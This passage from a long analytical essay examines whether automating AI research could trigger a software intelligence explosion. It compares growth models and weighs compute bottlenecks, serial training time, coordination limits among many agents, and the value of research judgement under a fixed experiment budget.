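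The weaker part of the objection is its evidence for robots. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's time horizons and assumes the trend will extend to physical work. METR's tasks are all done on a computer, so they don't show that a robot will soon be able to rewire a house. They are closer to AI research, since nearly all of that work happens on computers.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, instead criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. A task that holds up all the others is very profitable to automate, so companies would direct their research at it. AI companies have an unusually strong reason to try to automate research taste. The effort might fail, since a large reward doesn't make a problem solvable, but a model that leaves it out probably overstates how long bottlenecks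 last.

Coey also points out that the model has only one stock of ideas. Ideas that improve AI and ideas that improve tractors both go into that stock, so the model cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development.

### AI progress and economic growth

These models often appear to contradict each other because they predict different things. In Tadepalli's explosion, AI technology grows without limit, and the model does not include GDP. Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP. AI could improve enormously within a few years while GDP grew only a little faster, because hospitals, building sites and courts would need time to use it. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. So slow economic growth over the next few years would not show that top researchers were holding back AI.

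The slow GDP forecasts don't imply that AI research will be slow. Jones and Tonetti take the automation rate in their model from the past, and an explosion in AI software, if it happened, would enter the model as a sudden rise in that rate.

GDP can also be a poor measure of what AI changes. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) highlights a point in Jones's essay that discussions of AI focus on jobs and output and give less attention to possible gains in health. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that the harms of AI could also arrive before the growth, because nearly all weak links must improve before output rises much, while damage to a single link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system while still having little effect on GDP.

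The table compares the models. It includes Eth and Davidson's, which starts after AI has taken over all AI research.

| Model | What AI automates | σ | Pace of automation | What explodes, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | All AI research | Not used | Complete at the start | AI software, if r > 1; the date depends on the starting speed |
| Tadepalli | A growing share of AI research | 0.61 | Human share halves about every 7 months through better software | AI technology, in 49% of simulations; no date |
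| Davidson and colleagues, without bottlenecks | All software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1 | Complete at the start | The whole economy, within six years |
| Davidson and colleagues, with bottlenecks | A growing share of tasks across the economy | Below 1 | Must be fast enough to offset the bottlenecks | The whole economy, possibly; no date |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | A growing share of all tasks, including research | 0.3 | Human share halves in about 41 years at the initial rate | GDP, only after 2100 and only if AI eventually does every task |
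| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | A growing share of all tasks, including research | 0.3 | Human share halves in about 17 years at the initial rate | GDP, before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

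## Could compute or coordination bind before expert judgement?

Someone with perfect judgement about AI research would still need chips to test ideas. According to Anthropic, running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses computing power. Anthropic also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run at once and how soon it gets the results. Research may therefore run short of chips, or of time for experiments to finish, before it runs short of people who can choose good experiments.

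### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Researchers with few processors can partly compensate by designing each experiment more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far this goes, using estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing becomes cheaper relative to pay, a company that can easily replace staff with computing buys much more computing per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions hardly changes its mix.

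Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to the same data. The version that measures computing by the number of calculations gives an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2.58. This means companies use about six times as much computing per employee when pay doubles relative to the price of computing. Labour and computing would then be good substitutes, and a huge supply of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed set of chips.

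The other version counts near-frontier experiments, which are tests at close to the scale of the company's largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

The results differ because the two versions use different prices. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, while the largest models come to need a hundred times as many calculations. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. Over the period studied, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the price of a calculation is what matters, that share grew while computing got cheaper, as we would expect if computing could replace staff. If the price of a full-size experiment matters,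 the share grew while experiments got more expensive, presumably because companies couldn't do without them.

The data are too weak to show which version is right. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

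The choice of version strongly affects whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. If σ is above 1, the usual condition, r > 1, still applies. If σ is below 1, a fixed set of chips caps research output, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

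### Do experiments have to grow?

The Olmo team's 80 short test runs show that useful experiments can be far smaller than the final model. If a company can predict full-size results from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model this is a one-time gain, and tests must still grow as the largest models do. AI would ease the compute limit further only if it became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

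Some methods make such predictions hard. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. Davidson agrees that such methods weaken the case for an intelligence explosion on a fixed set of chips, because part of their past benefit came from larger training runs. But Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would keep this part small, and concludes that the effect is probably minor. Companies have not published the data needed to check.

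### Nine hundred times as much labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024 they considered a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In this scenario, the company has enough extra computing power to run the copies, and its supply of chips for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate.

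The scenario copies all employees, including the best, so it removes any shortage of experts. Most interviewees still thought the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. They guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast. One pointed out that researchers already had a backlog of experiments waiting for processors.

The interviewees expected small experiments to benefit most, because writing the code is much of the work. Large experiments would gain less, since teams usually find bugs at a smaller scale first. The interviewees disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One said that many people already do this very well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so better researchers might find more of those.

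Five people from the interviewers' own contacts are a small and biased sample, and Forethought says they probably represent researchers who expect fast progress. This makes their highest guess, only 20-fold, more striking.

### How much of the acceleration comes from chips

A middle position is that chips slow research down without capping it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt uses the formula

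algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45

If AI makes everyone at a company work four times as fast and the number of chips stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes a third of overall AI progress to larger training runs, so overall progress is only about 1.75 times as fast. These figures depend on exponents that Greenblatt chose by judgement. If the exponent on labour were 0.3 or 0.7, both of which Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible, algorithms would improve 1.5 or 2.6 times as fast.

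This formula corresponds to a σ of 1. With chips fixed, it raises the threshold for a software intelligence explosion from r = 1 to about r = 1.8. (Estimates of r that already allow for a fixed supply of chips, such as Eth and Davidson's, should not face this higher threshold as well.)

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works in the other direction, starting from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Cotra estimates that algorithms improved two to three times as fast, which would require labour to become four to nine times as productive. She thinks the figure may now need to be about ten to sustain the faster pace as ideas get harder to find.

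METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, which may be too much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, Greenblatt's exponents attribute 55% of the combined gain to labour, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records.

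*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Not all of this goes to research, but growth this fast could explain why METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether the finding would hold if the company could no longer buy more chips.

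In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2026), also treats computing as central, calling it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. But researchers need chips to find better algorithms, even if the final training run is fairly small.

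### Training runs take time

More chips don't remove every delay. Suppose a company takes 56 days to train and evaluate a model, as the Olmo team did, and its researchers then need 44 days to study the results and prepare the next one. If AI did the researchers' part instantly, the cycle would shrink from 100 days to 56, making it only 1.8 times as fast. A second cluster would let the company train two models at once, but it couldn't use what it learned from one to improve the other.

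Each step of a training run needs the result of the step before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of experiments. Extra processors allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run requires faster chips or other technical advances. Serial depth is one reason for the minimum generation time in Ord's argument.

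However, if better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given model, the company can train that model in about 28 days rather than 56. It may instead choose to spend the full 56 days training a better model. Researchers also learn a lot from experiments that finish within hours, so training time is a serious limit mainly on what they can learn only from a large run.

### Dividing research among many workers

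The usual equation for ideas allows for duplicated effort but puts no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast.

Trammell argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress, because they have to divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests. In Trammell's model, once the researchers reach the limit, adding more does nothing until better methods of dividing and coordinating work raise the limit. Trammell calls these methods parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents as an example.

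Growth after full automation then depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour and other inputs, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly than those inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may bring a higher growth rate without endless acceleration.

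AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. A new agent can start with everything its colleagues know and read all their experiment logs, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in the limit. But copies of one model share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody knows how many agents a company could use productively. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

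The experiment would need a further comparison, because adding agents would also stop helping if the agents had already found every improvement they could. Researchers could compare 1,000 agents working for one day with 100 agents working for ten days. If the smaller group gets much further, the larger one was probably limited by poor coordination or too little time to run tests one after another. If both stop at the same point, they may have run out of improvements they can find. A problem with a clear score is also easier to divide than a whole research programme, so the result would probably overstate how much adding agents would help AI research in general.

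### A fixed budget of experiments

A shortage of chips can make good judgement more or less valuable, depending on how severe the shortage is. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas, of which 50 would work. An ordinary researcher can't tell them apart, so 5% of that researcher's experiments succeed. A top researcher can pick out 200 promising ideas that include 30 of the 50 that would work. If the company tests those 200 first, 15% of them succeed, compared with 2.5% of the remaining 800.

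| Experiments the company can run | Successes with an ordinary researcher | Successes with a top researcher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 600 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Up to 200 experiments, compute and judgement are complements, because each additional experiment makes the top researcher more valuable. Beyond that, compute starts to replace judgement, and a company that can test every idea doesn't need judgement about which ones to test. AI companies are probably in the upper rows of the table, because their staff have more ideas than they can pursue. If AI supplied ten times as many ideas of the same quality, the turning point would move from 200 experiments to 2,000.

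The top researcher's advantage also depends on whether the problem has structure to find. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* contrasts problems where each result is independent of the others with problems that have a hidden structure. When results are independent, intelligence helps with little more than remembering what people have already tried, so everybody would have the ordinary researcher's 5% success rate and chips would be the only limit. When there is structure, as in protein folding, a good model of earlier results can predict new ones. The large differences between models on TasteVal suggest that at least some AI research has structure.

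Even when judgement is valuable, a company may need very little of it. If a top researcher takes two hours to choose and interpret an experiment, 100 experiments a month take 200 hours, a little more than one person's working month. Ten such people could handle about 800 experiments a month. Their time would limit research only after the number of experiments grew eightfold, which would take a year and a half if the number quadrupled every year. If the computing power used per experiment grew as fast as the company's total, the company would still run 100 experiments a month and the ten experts would always have time to spare. Their choices would still affect how many experiments succeed, but hiring more people like them would not speed up research.

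If AI chose ideas to test better than the top researcher, the shortage of experiments would be a reason to give that person fewer of them. Suppose the AI's own list of 200 ideas includes 40 good ones. With 100 experiments, the AI gets 20 successes and the top researcher gets 15, so the company loses an average of 0.05 successes for each experiment it reserves for the person. A person could still contribute by noticing good ideas that the AI overlooks, as Bohr might among a hundred Einsteins. But with so few experiments, the company should test such an idea only if it is more likely to work than the next one on the AI's list.
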